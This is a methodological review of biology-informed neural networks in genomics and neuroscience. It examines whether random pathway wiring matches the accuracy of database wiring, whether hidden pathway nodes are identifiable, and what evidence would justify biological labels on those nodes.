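In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 15 published models that use pathway databases to predict outcomes such as cancer survival, drug response and Alzheimer's disease. They trained each version on 20 different splits of the data. Their random masks keep the number of genes per pathway but not the number of pathways per gene. They used settings chosen for the database versions, which if anything favours those versions.

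Random links did about as well as the database's links in 12 models and significantly better in MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN. The table shows the averages for these three and two others. The C-index is the share of patient pairs whose order of survival a model predicts correctly, and R² is the share of variation it explains.

| Model | Task | Measure | Database links | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
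| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |

The three advantages for random links are tiny, and the MPVNN average combines large differences in both directions. Random links did better in six of MPVNN's ten cancers, including colorectal cancer (0.746 against 0.651), but much worse in liver cancer (0.598 against 0.710). Caranzano and colleagues tried 30 different random masks on five of the models and found that their original mask had not performed unusually well. They didn't include MPVNN in this test, so its large gaps may come from one good or bad mask.

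The random masks also spread the links more evenly. In PathDNN, a gene belongs to 8.4 pathways on average, but half the genes belong to three or fewer. Random links give every gene about eight, so most genes gain routes to the output. This might explain the slight advantage of random links. Testing a random mask that keeps each gene's original number of pathways would show whether it does.

Caranzano and colleagues suspect that pathway databases help mainly by making networks sparse. To test whether the databases provide the best level of sparsity, they trained five models with random masks that removed between 60% and 99% of the possible links. Most databases remove about 97–99%. The databases' level of sparsity was never significantly better than the best random level, and it was significantly worse in DeepKEGG and in BINN, a network for protein measurements. However, they chose the best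 level using the test results, which favours the random masks because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

These results support the claim that the choice of links made little difference to accuracy. They support the paper's title less strongly, because comparing two equally sparse networks can't show whether sparsity itself helps. That requires a comparison with denser networks, which the paper makes for only a third of the models.

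The networks also ranked known disease genes highly with either wiring. Among DeepKEGG's 100 top-ranked features, 21 had known links to tumours with the database's wiring and 20 with random wiring. These counts don't show whether the two lists contain the same genes, or how many tumour-linked genes a random list of 100 would include. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes had significantly higher SHAP scores than other genes with either wiring.

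Caranzano and colleagues correlated the feature rankings from the biological and randomised versions of each network and got 0.40 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN. They call this a sign of alignment, but the figures are hard to judge without knowing how well the rankings from two replicates with the same wiring agree. For PASNet, random wiring makes almost no difference to the ranking if replicates correlate at 0.45, but a large difference if they correlate at 0.95.

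Highly predictive individual genes might have hidden a benefit of the pathways, so Caranzano and colleagues removed the most predictive features step by step and compared the two versions again. They found no significant difference at any step.

### Conflicting results for P-NET

An earlier study of P-NET, one of the 15 models, had found that its links do matter. In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) trained P-NET from 30 random starting points with the Reactome links and from 30 with permuted links. The permuted networks had a significantly lower area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall.

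The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the comparison by Caranzano and colleagues, P-NET had an average AUC of 0.899 with the database's links and between 0.887 and 0.896 with random links, depending on which layers they randomised. The standard deviations were 0.021 to 0.027. If we treat the 20 runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.008, so the test could easily miss a benefit of 0.01. Pairing the runs by split makes the test somewhat more sensitive.

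Pedersen and colleagues varied only the starting weights and always used the same 102 test patients. Their test can detect a much smaller difference, but the difference might not hold for other patients. Both results are consistent with a small benefit from the real links.

The type of randomisation may matter too. Pedersen and colleagues report keeping the number of weights and the sparsity, but don't mention the number of links per node. In BINN, which uses Reactome as P-NET does, 2,603 links join 2,585 pathways, so each pathway has about one link to a broader one. Scattering these links at random would leave about 37% of the pathways with no link to a broader one. These dead ends could make the network perform worse for reasons unrelated to biology, although P-NET's separate prediction after each layer would reduce this effect.

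Glettig and colleagues also compared their new version of P-NET with a randomly wired network that had the same number of links. Accuracy was similar, but P-NET's pathway scores varied less between runs, which they attribute to the biological wiring. They don't say whether they drew new random links for each run. If they did, the same node would receive different genes each time, and its score would vary for that reason alone.

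Even if its links stay fixed across runs, a random network may have fewer hubs than the biological one, and hubs get consistently high scores in P-NET whether or not the labels are real. A fairer test would use one random mask for all runs and give each node as many links as it has in the biological network.

### Evidence that the links matter

Fortelny and Bock shuffled the links of their T cell receptor network but kept its overall structure. The shuffled networks generally predicted less accurately than the original, but before any correction for the wiring, the shuffled networks' top nodes matched known regulators of the receptor about as well as the original's did. A match with the literature is therefore weak evidence for the database's links.

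After Fortelny and Bock subtracted the scores obtained with control inputs, the original network was among those with the strongest match. A few shuffled networks did about as well, but these closely resembled the original. Fortelny and Bock take this as evidence that the real links matter. The resemblance also means that their shuffling left some of the biology in place, so the test may underestimate the value of the links.

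Links between proteins also matter in EMOGI, a graph neural network that predicts which genes contribute to cancer. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance fell substantially when EMOGI's developers swapped pairs of links until all the links had changed. The swaps kept each protein's number of links, so this is good evidence that the specific links helped. But EMOGI classifies genes, and the links represent interactions between genes. A network that classifies patients uses the same links for every patient, so they can help only by guiding how it combines each patient's measurements.

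Outside genetics, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) applied the strict test to a network that is wired like a fly's brain and controls a simulated fly. Rewiring the network while preserving each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing links raised the fly's orientation error during fast turns from 8.29 to 13.55. The test can therefore detect a large benefit from biological wiring.

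### Gains over other kinds of model

Many reported gains come from comparisons that can't separate the value of the links from other advantages. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, predicted the flowering time of maize from DNA. Their network ranked plants more accurately than a standard linear model in most comparisons. But they used gene activity data to choose the network's genes and links, while the linear model used DNA alone. The gain could have come from those extra data, from the network's ability to learn nonlinear effects, or from the links.

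On simulated plants, their network made much smaller errors than conventional neural networks. They had built it from the same equations that generated the data, so the result shows what a network might achieve with complete and correct knowledge, which no database offers. They cite Pedersen and colleagues' result as evidence that random links do worse, but that result comes from one model and one split of the patients.

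Coşkun and colleagues re-examined two graph networks that classify cancer subtypes. In their original papers, both networks had outperformed models without biological links. In almost all settings, simple models that ignore the links did better than the networks, especially logistic regression, which neither original paper had tried. Deleting every link between genes lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 1.4%.

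One of the networks also has a part with two hidden layers that ignores the links. The network's developers compared the whole network with a separate model with three hidden layers. When Coşkun and colleagues reduced the separate model to two layers, it did about as well as the whole network, so most of the reported gain probably came from the difference in the number of layers.

To check that such networks can use links, Coşkun and colleagues made artificial data in which linked features carried the same signal. On these data, networks with the links beat those without, and deleting all the links removed the advantage. Graph networks can therefore use links that carry useful information. In the real patient data, either the biological links held little extra information about cancer subtypes, or these particular networks failed to use it.

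Verlaan, Lieftinck and colleagues at Delft University of Technology study the same question for the Gene Ontology. Their model, GONNECT, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They can put the ontology's links in the compressing half, the reconstructing half, both or neither, and the version with neither serves as a control. The first version of their paper, *GONNECT* (2025), presents the model as a way to learn which biological processes distinguish types of cancer. The 2026 revision has a more cautious title, *A critical evaluation of Gene Ontology priors in biologically-informed neural networks*, and adds comparisons with two other biology-informed autoencoders, OntoVAE and VEGA.

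GONNECT also has a variant with "soft links", which the ontology doesn't contain but the network may use. The first version of the paper suggests that these can reveal new interactions between processes. A soft link may also help just because it gives the network another route for information. One could test this by removing some known links from the ontology and checking whether the network recovers them more often than random ones.

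### Add false links and see whether training removes them

Another approach keeps the database's links and adds false ones. *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) does this with LEMBAS, a network that simulates how signals travel through a cell. If the database's links help the network fit the data and the false ones don't, training should give the false links smaller weights.

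They added 100 random links to each network while preserving how connected the nodes were. They used two sets of measurements from immune cells and one artificial dataset. Training included L2 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks unneeded weights. For each dataset, they trained 50 networks at each of three penalty strengths.

Their score, the relative residual area, compares the sizes of the weights in the two groups. Let $F(w)$ be the share of links in a group whose weight has a size of at most $w$. Then

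$$\text{RRA} = \frac{\int_0^\infty \big(1 - F_{\text{false}}(w)\big)\,dw}{\int_0^\infty \big(1 - F_{\text{database}}(w)\big)\,dw}$$

Each integral equals the average size of the weights in its group. If the average weight size is 0.02 for false links and 0.05 for database links, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that training treats both groups alike, and a score of 0 means that it removes all the false links.

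The score was below 1 in seven of the nine settings. The two settings that failed used the weaker penalties on the larger set of cell measurements, and one of them gave the best predictions for that dataset. Choosing the penalty by accuracy alone would therefore have produced a network that didn't favour the database's links.

A low score doesn't show that any particular link is real. On the artificial data, where the true weights are known, a network's score correlated at only −0.38 with its accuracy in recovering them. LEMBAS itself generated these data, so the network had the right form to fit them. Nordenstorm and colleagues found no general cut-off below which an analyst could safely delete links, and they describe the test as necessary but insufficient.

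Random false links are also easier to remove than many real errors would be. For example, a database might wrongly link a pathway to a protein whose activity always equals that of the true regulator. The squared-weight penalty, like dropout, favours splitting the weight equally between the two proteins, so the false link keeps half of it. Coşkun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their artificial data. Their networks tolerated up to 40% extra random links, but one network lost its advantage when three of a group's 16 features were moved to the wrong group.

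### Which signals P-NET can find

Real links can improve accuracy only if the data contain a signal that those links help the network find. The P-NET team simulated such signals in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025). They compared P-NET with random forests rather than with randomly wired networks, but the results help to explain why real and random wiring often perform equally well.

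In the first set of simulations, some of the 100 genes had different average values in the two classes. Others differed only in how they correlated with one another, so a network had to combine genes to use them. With 1,000 samples, stronger correlations almost never improved P-NET's predictions. With 10,000 samples and no difference in averages, stronger correlations raised the AUPRC from 0.50 (chance level) to 0.88.

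P-NET also used the correlations less when single genes were informative. With 10,000 samples and moderate correlations, its top-ranked genes included 80% of those that differed only in their correlations, but 60% when other genes had strongly different averages. An important combination of genes can therefore rank low because the network learned an easier signal.

For the second set, Miller and colleagues took real mutation data from 943 prostate cancer patients, split the patients at random into two classes and changed how often one gene was mutated in each. P-NET did best when 5–20% of the control class had the mutation. When only 0.1% had it, P-NET failed even if the odds of a mutation were 30 times higher in the other class. This is unsurprising, because at those odds about 14 of the roughly 470 patients in that class (2.9%) would have the mutation, and the rest would look the same as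 the controls.

Even when the gene had no relation to the class, it ranked higher the more often it was mutated. This supports the suspicion that TP53 scored high on shuffled labels partly because it is often mutated. Miller and colleagues advise ignoring gene ranks when a network predicts no better than chance.

They also added inherited mutations to P-NET's usual tumour data. Its predictions didn't improve, but BRCA2, a gene whose inherited mutations are linked to metastatic prostate cancer, rose from rank 388 to rank 78 of 4,854. They see this as a better interpretation at the same accuracy. However, the data covered inherited mutations in only 824 genes, chosen for their role in cancer, and having this extra input might by itself raise those genes' ranks. Shuffling the inherited mutations among patients would show how far BRCA2 rises without any real signal.

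### Why equal accuracy doesn't make the nodes meaningless

Two networks can be equally accurate even if only one has meaningful nodes. Suppose genes 1 and 2 form pathway A, genes 3 and 4 form pathway B, and a patient's risk is the number of these genes that are damaged. In the real wiring, node A receives genes 1 and 2 and node B receives genes 3 and 4. In the random wiring, node A receives genes 1 and 3 and node B receives genes 2 and 4. Each node counts its damaged genes and the output adds the counts, so both networks are always right, but node A measures the damage to pathway A only in the real wiring.

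The wiring affects accuracy if the risk depends on combinations within a pathway. Suppose each pathway has a backup, so the risk is the number of pathways in which both genes are damaged. With $x_i = 1$ for a damaged gene and 0 for an intact one,

$$s = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \max(0,\; x_3 + x_4 - 1)$$

The real wiring can compute this with one node per pathway. If the output only adds the two nodes, the random wiring can't, because the effect of gene 1 then can't depend on gene 2. Further layers could combine the genes again, so a deeper network with random links might still do well.

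We would therefore expect a tie if single genes carry most of the signal, if there are too few patients to learn the combinations, or if later layers make up for the wrong links. P-NET's prostate dataset has about 1,000 patients, and in the simulations P-NET could hardly use correlations between genes with that many samples. P-NET might tie with a random network even if every link in Reactome were correct and every node represented its pathway, so the tie isn't evidence that the nodes are meaningless.

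The tie means that designers can't use accuracy as evidence for the node names. A list of known disease genes doesn't support the names either, since the genes are inputs and keep their correct names in both versions. A stricter test would compare the pathway scores between the two versions. If a node called "DNA repair" scores just as high after it receives 30 random genes, its score isn't evidence that DNA repair matters to the disease.

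## Check whether hidden nodes carry the biology they are named after

A high score for a node called "DNA repair" supports a conclusion about DNA repair only if the node's activation rises and falls with DNA repair in the patients. Training fits only the outcomes, so whether the node still matches its name afterwards depends partly on how tightly the outcomes constrain what it computes.

### Identifiability and overlapping pathways

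Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown quantities in a model, such as a network's weights, and $P_\theta$ for the distribution of observations that the model predicts with those values. In the standard definition, which Méloux and colleagues also use, the model is identifiable if different values always predict different observations:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

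If two sets of weights predict the same observations, no amount of such data can distinguish them. Ordinary networks have this problem too, as the many circuits for XOR showed. Biology-informed networks have it whenever two pathways share a gene.

Suppose the outcome depends on the activity of three genes,

$$y = g_1 + 2g_2 + g_3$$

Pathway 1 contains genes 1 and 2, pathway 2 contains genes 2 and 3, and the output adds the two pathway nodes, $P_1 + P_2$. The mask allows gene 2 to enter both nodes. For any number $t$, the network

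$$P_1 = g_1 + t\,g_2, \qquad P_2 = (2 - t)\,g_2 + g_3$$

predicts the outcome perfectly for every patient. With $t = 2$, the whole effect of gene 2 passes through pathway 1, and with $t = 0$ it passes through pathway 2. Take a patient with gene values (1, 3, 1), whose outcome is 8. The first network gives pathway 1 an activation of 7 and pathway 2 an activation of 1, and the second network gives the reverse. Two analysts would name different pathways as the active one, and data from a million more patients wouldn't settle it.

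The ambiguity grows if the weights from the pathways to the output can also vary. The network then has six weights, two into each pathway node and one out of each, but the outcomes determine only the total effect of each of the three genes. They don't determine the scale of either node (including its sign) or how gene 2's effect is split between the two nodes.

The problem affects some nodes less than others. In a linear network like this one, if a pathway shares no genes with any other and connects directly to the output, only the scale and sign of its node are undetermined. Even then, the node computes the combination of its genes that best predicts the outcome, which may not be the combination that measures the pathway's activity.

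### Students with the right wiring

In May 2026, *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* tested networks under ideal conditions. The researchers generated outcomes from a teacher network whose gene-to-pathway weights they knew, then trained student networks with the same wiring on the inputs and outcomes. The data contained no noise and the students belonged to the correct model class, so they could in principle have copied the teacher exactly.

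The students reproduced the teacher's outputs perfectly but did not recover its gene-to-pathway weights or its pathway activations. This held for classification, regression and survival tasks, and when the researchers varied the biological structure and network depth. The researchers argue that real biology is a harder case because nobody observes the mechanism directly. They add that the training objectives of widely used biology-informed networks don't constrain pathway weights or activations, so these networks learn under the same conditions as the students.

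The damage from such a failure depends on its form. If a student's node equals the teacher's node multiplied by −2, all its weights are wrong, but it still ranks the patients in exactly the reverse order. One outside measurement would be enough to correct it. If the student routes gene 2 through the other pathway, the node ranks the patients differently, and changing its sign or scale can't fix that.

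The paper also describes neural network parameters in general as "already known to be nonidentifiable", which is too broad. According to *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025), earlier work showed that if an oversized student matches a teacher on every possible input, its nodes copy the teacher's weights, apart from harmless symmetries such as the order of the nodes. This result depends on the nodes responding nonlinearly, unlike those in the three-gene example, and on the match holding for every input, including inputs that never occur in the data.

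The second condition is hard to meet with patient data. Suppose each pathway node replaces negative values with zero, and gene activities are never negative. Then both nodes stay above zero for every patient, and the networks with $t = 2$ and $t = 0$ still agree. They differ on inputs that no patient has, such as (−3, 1, 0), where the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2.

Training can also fail to recover a network's parameters even when recovery is mathematically possible. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) found that a student of the same size as its teacher usually can't recover the teacher's parameters with standard training. It instead trains several students with extra nodes, then groups the nodes with similar weights. This worked on small networks, but reaching a low enough error in larger ones takes a great deal of computing. The later paper improves the method by choosing inputs for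 which the teacher's outputs are especially informative. A researcher who has the teacher network can run it on any input, but can't find a patient with whatever combination of gene activities the method selects.

*Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. A quantity is structurally identifiable if perfect, continuous observation would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available samples, which are noisy and limited in number, are enough. For example, if a pathway node levels off at high values, gene 1 has less effect in patients whose gene 2 has already raised the node, which would reveal that gene 2 acts through pathway 1. But detecting this effect requires information from combinations of genes, and in simulations by Miller and colleagues, P-NET could hardly use combinations with 1,000 samples. A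 pathway's activity might therefore be identifiable in theory but not from the data in a typical cancer study.

### What can supply the missing information

We need evidence other than the outcomes to determine $t$. The table shows which experiments could provide it for the patient with gene values (1, 3, 1).

| | $t = 2$ | $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 8 | 8 |
| Outcome after lowering gene 2 to 0 | 2 | 2 |
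| Outcome after blocking pathway 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Activity of pathway 1 | 7 | 1 |

Blocking pathway 1 downstream of the shared gene, for example with a drug against a protein that only this pathway uses, distinguishes the two networks. A drug that also affected pathway 2 would make the result harder to interpret. Lowering the shared gene's activity, the obvious experiment, doesn't distinguish them because the gene's total effect is the same whichever pathway carries it.

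Measuring the pathway's activity works as well. If a measurement gives pathway 1 a value of 4, then $1 + 3t = 4$ and $t = 1$. An error of up to 0.6 in the measurement leaves an error of up to 0.2 in $t$. Laboratory measurements rarely come in the same units as a node's activation, so the analyst also has to estimate a conversion factor $c$, and that takes at least one more patient with a different ratio of gene 1 to gene 2. The designer can put such measurements into the training objective:

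$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{all patients}} (y - \hat y)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{measured patients}} (m_1 - c\,P_1)^2$$

Here $\hat y$ is the network's prediction, $m_1$ is the measured activity and $\lambda$ determines how much the measurements count. The second sum can cover far fewer patients than the first.

Constraining the weights is easier but less reliable. Requiring all weights to be positive rules out reversed nodes and limits $t$ to between 0 and 2, and fixing each node's variance removes the freedom of scale, but neither determines $t$ within that range. A penalty on squared weights pushes $t$ to 1, the equal split, as dropout does. Replicate networks would then all have $t = 1$ even if gene 2 acted entirely through pathway 1 in real cells. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights leaves $t$ undetermined, since $|t| + |2-t|$ equals 2 for any $t$ between 0 and 2.

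Nordenstorm and colleagues added false links to a signalling network, and training weakened those links when the penalty was strong enough. This result also doesn't test whether the nodes carry the biology they are named after, for the same reason. In the three-gene example, all four links are real, but their strengths are ambiguous.

A constraint helps when it is true of the biology. *ORN*, a model that infers which groups of genes are disturbed in a patient's tumour, combines its hidden nodes with OR gates, which switch on if any input is on. In 20 experiments on synthetic data, an ordinary neural network of similar design had an error comparable to ORN's but recovered the planted pathways with only around 50% accuracy. ORN recovered them more accurately because its OR-gate assumption suited the data. Synthetic data can't show whether real pathways combine in this way, so a designer who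 relies on the assumption needs separate evidence for it.

### A model of the fly's visual system

Researchers can compare node activations with reality most directly when each node represents a physical object they can record, as in connectome-constrained networks, whose nodes represent neurons. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, reconstructed from electron microscope images. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes such a network for the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion.

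The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The number of synapses (contact points) between two neurons sets the relative strength of their connection, and data on the chemicals the neurons use determine whether it excites or inhibits. Neurons of the same type share their unknown properties. These constraints leave 734 numbers to learn, compared with about 71,000 weights in P-NET. Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, without recordings of neural activity, and then compared its neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

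They trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that performed the task best. Some fly neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The median prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where it is known, and the best single version was right for 30. The models also predicted that the T4 and T5 cells detect motion and that the cells providing their input don't. This supports the names on the nodes much more strongly than a list of familiar genes at the top of a ranking does, because it compares the activity of each named unit with activity measured in the same cell type.

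The same study shows how little the task alone decides. One kind of T4 cell, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. Across the 50 models, its responses formed three clusters:

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The correct cluster had the lowest error, but only by about 0.4% compared with the cluster that preferred the opposite direction. The software that reads the motion estimate from the neurons is trained along with them, so it can probably adapt to either direction, much as an outgoing weight can compensate for a reversed pathway node. In the models with the wrong direction, two types of input cell, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. If researchers keep only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion, Mi4 and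 Mi9 also have the correct preferences, so one measurement can correct several nodes.

Lappalainen and colleagues also removed constraints one at a time. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown properties still predicted the preference for light or dark accurately, so training contributes little to that result, but they predicted the direction of motion poorly. Models given only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly even after training. The individual connections were enough to predict which cells detect motion, but not the direction each one prefers.

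To find out when the approach should work, they trained networks on handwritten digits to serve as artificial brains, then tried to reconstruct each one's activity from its wiring and task. The median correlation between true and reconstructed neural activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but fell to 0.38 when 80% did. Adding noisy estimates of the connection strengths raised the median above 0.9 at every connection density.

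This result does not necessarily contradict the teacher-student study, even though pathway networks are sparser than 10%, because the measures differ. A median correlation of 0.85 means that half of the neurons did worse, and a student can come fairly close to a teacher's activity without recovering its weights. Every neuron in the simulation was also either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, whereas a gene in P-NET can raise or lower a pathway node's activity. Synapse counts helped most in the simulation, and pathway databases rarely provide anything like them.

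### Recordings from a few neurons

If wiring and task leave several solutions, researchers can add recordings. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many they need, using teacher and student networks that share the same connections. The student isn't given the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons and then checked whether it matched the others too. Two of the teachers had the wiring of real fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks the direction of the adult's head.

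A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance, but student networks without the wiring failed to predict them. The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, not on how many neurons it has. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is a mixture of five patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can predict much of the rest, and adding another 1,000 neurons that follow the same patterns makes the task no harder. The theory can also be used to choose which neurons to record first.

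Their fuller account, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, adds that a connectome is often not enough to constrain a network that performs a specific task, and that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. This suggests that measuring a few well-chosen pathways in a pathway network could help to determine the others. The number of measurements needed might be much larger than in the fly, though, because the student networks were given the connections and had to learn only the neurons' properties, while a pathway network has to learn the strength of every link.

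A model that fits recordings may also still respond incorrectly when someone interferes with the circuit. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved predictions of how the circuit responds, both in simulations and in recordings from mice. Predicting the effect of an intervention not used in fitting is hard to do by accident. Drugs that block a single pathway allow a similar test for pathway nodes.

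### Recovering the terms of an equation

The other networks called "biologically informed", which fit measurements while obeying a differential equation, face the same problem. Researchers can study it precisely there, because they can generate data from a known equation. Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks*, did this for equations that describe how a population, such as a layer of cells, spreads and grows:

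$$u_t = \big(D(u)\,u_x - V(u)\,u\big)_x + G(u)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the density at position $x$ and time $t$, and a subscript marks a rate of change, so $u_t$ is how fast the density changes over time. $D$ describes random spreading, $V$ directed movement and $G$ growth. One network learns the density, and three others learn $D$, $V$ and $G$ separately. Training penalises both errors in the density and violations of the equation.

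A good fit doesn't guarantee the right functions. If the density is the same everywhere at the start, it has no slope, so both movement terms drop out and the equation reduces to growth alone. A network could learn any $D$ and $V$ from such data and still fit perfectly. Less extreme data can leave several combinations almost impossible to tell apart. Crossley and colleagues warn that small changes in the design or training may barely change the fitted density but substantially change the functions, which are usually what the biologist wants.

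Across five test equations, moderately flexible networks recovered the functions better than very flexible ones, and intermediate learning rates and batch sizes were the best compromise. The two penalties also had to be balanced. If the equation penalty has too little weight, the network can fit the measurements well but still learn the wrong mechanism, and if it has too much, the network fits them less well.

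These recommendations apply when the biologist already knows which processes are at work, because the networks were given information on whether spreading, movement or growth was present. With real data, the analyst can still check the learned functions by using them to solve the equation from the starting density and comparing the result with the measurements. Repeating this with a new experiment that starts from a different density would be a stricter check, because functions that compensate for each other in one experiment may not do so in another.

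*Physiologically Constrained Deep Learning in Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling*, a review of drug modelling, draws a similar conclusion about networks that build in the body's organs and the conservation of mass. It calls these networks "mechanism-inspired" rather than "mechanism-preserving", because training fits the parameters to the data, and a network can satisfy every constraint while using a shortcut that does not match physiology.

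### What laboratory follow-up has tested

Developers of biology-informed networks often support their interpretations with experiments, and it matters which part of the network each experiment tests.

The Ideker Lab describes the artificial neurons in DCell, the yeast model, as "directly coupled" to the components and pathways of cells, but this coupling is in how the neurons are wired. *Developing the D-Cell* also reports that the model simulates growth nearly as accurately as laboratory observations, but growth is the output it was trained on. Chen and Lu cite cases in which DCell's account of a gene deletion agreed with independent experiments. These are more relevant because they concern what happens inside the cell, though they are still individual examples. A test of whether subsystems represent the processes they are named after would compare their activations with measurements of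 those processes across many yeast strains, and would include subsystems picked at random.

Some checks of node activations are partly circular. *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies* describes BioVNN, a network that predicts which genes a cancer cell needs to survive. Its developers compared cell lines that depend on the gene ITGAV with cell lines that don't, expecting a difference in the pathways that contain ITGAV. But they had trained the network to predict this dependence, so nodes that help with the prediction will tend to differ between the two groups, whether or not they measure the pathway. The developers also expected other pathways to show no such difference. That is a stricter test, but the network's wiring can produce this result too.

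Elmarakeby and colleagues made a similar comparison in P-NET and found that node activations differed more between primary and metastatic tumours in the later layers and in highly ranked nodes. Any trained classifier is likely to show this pattern, since the layers near the output have to separate the classes.

The researchers showed that prostate cancer cells grow less without the MDM4 gene, and they also tested its relationship with TP53. The MDM4 protein restrains TP53, which protects against cancer, so blocking MDM4 should have a larger effect in cells where TP53 is intact. Prostate cells with intact TP53 were more sensitive to RO-5963, a drug that inhibits MDM4, than the three lines with mutated TP53. This supports a specific relationship between the two genes and suggests which patients might benefit. The drug also inhibits the related protein MDM2, so the effect may not come from MDM4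 alone, but disabling the MDM4 gene directly had already shown that the cells need it.

None of these experiments measured or changed a pathway's activity and compared it with a P-NET pathway node. Their results would have been the same if P-NET had used random links above the gene layer, provided MDM4 still ranked highly. The simulations by Miller and colleagues have the same limit, because the researchers added signals to genes and counted how many of those genes P-NET found.

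Confirming a few top hits also gives little evidence about the remaining nodes. Suppose researchers test three nodes and all three names prove correct. If only half of all the names were correct, this would still happen one time in eight. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of correct names could be as low as 37%. To show that at least 95% of the names are correct, researchers would need 59 successes out of 59. These figures assume that the nodes are chosen at random. Researchers usually pick highly ranked hits that already make biological sense, so their successes can't be generalized to the 3,007 pathways in P-NET.

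Follow-up experiments would be more informative if they included low-ranked genes for comparison. Many genes slow the growth of cancer cells when disabled, so confirming one highly ranked gene means less if low-ranked genes often give the same result. Elmarakeby and colleagues already had suitable data from their drug-resistance screen, which covered thousands of genetic sequences besides MDM4. Checking whether P-NET's highly ranked genes generally scored above its low-ranked ones in that screen would test the ranking as a whole. The equivalent test for pathway nodes is to block highly ranked and low-ranked pathways and see whether the effects follow the ranking.

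### When a name has earned trust

An analyst can find out cheaply which nodes have a chance of being identifiable, by running the teacher-student test on the network in question:

1. Keep the real gene data and the real mask, choose the weights at random, and calculate every patient's pathway activations and outcome.
2. Train several students on these outcomes, with as many patients as the actual study has.
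3. For each node, correlate the student's activations with the teacher's in held-out patients, ignoring the sign.
4. Compare the result with an untrained student's.

Step 4 is necessary because student and teacher nodes receive the same genes, so they correlate even if the student has learned nothing about the pathway from training. In the three-gene example, if the genes vary independently and by the same amount, the two versions of $P_1$ have a correlation of 0.45 even though they treat gene 2 completely differently. Recovering a node from noiseless outcomes is necessary but not sufficient for recovering it from real patients with the same training.

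The name has earned trust as a description of the node's activity if the following also hold for that node.

- **Replicates agree on its activations.** Their importance scores can agree while the activations don't, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that even the scores vary between trainings. Agreement is necessary, but a weight penalty can produce it without any evidence from the data.
- **Its activation follows an independent measurement of the pathway** in samples that played no part in training. It should do so better than the plain average of the pathway's genes, which needs no network, and better than nodes with other names.
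- **Interventions on the pathway have the predicted effect.** Blocking the pathway in cells should change the outcome by about as much as silencing the node changes the network's output, and blocking other pathways should match the effects of silencing their own nodes.

*Toward trustworthy virtual cells* calls for published work to report what an explanation covers, how stable it is across seeds or datasets, and which external evidence supports it. Papers vary in how well they do this. *Knowledge-driven interpretable neural networks provide mechanistic insight* (Ke and Yu, 2026) describes each weight in its pathway model as a "candidate functional coefficient". The word "candidate" is appropriate until a measurement or an intervention has tested the weight.

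A node that fails these conditions can still contribute to accurate predictions. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* recommends keeping such a model for prediction and withdrawing its mechanistic labels. For a pathway network, that means writing "the node that receives the DNA repair genes" instead of "DNA repair".
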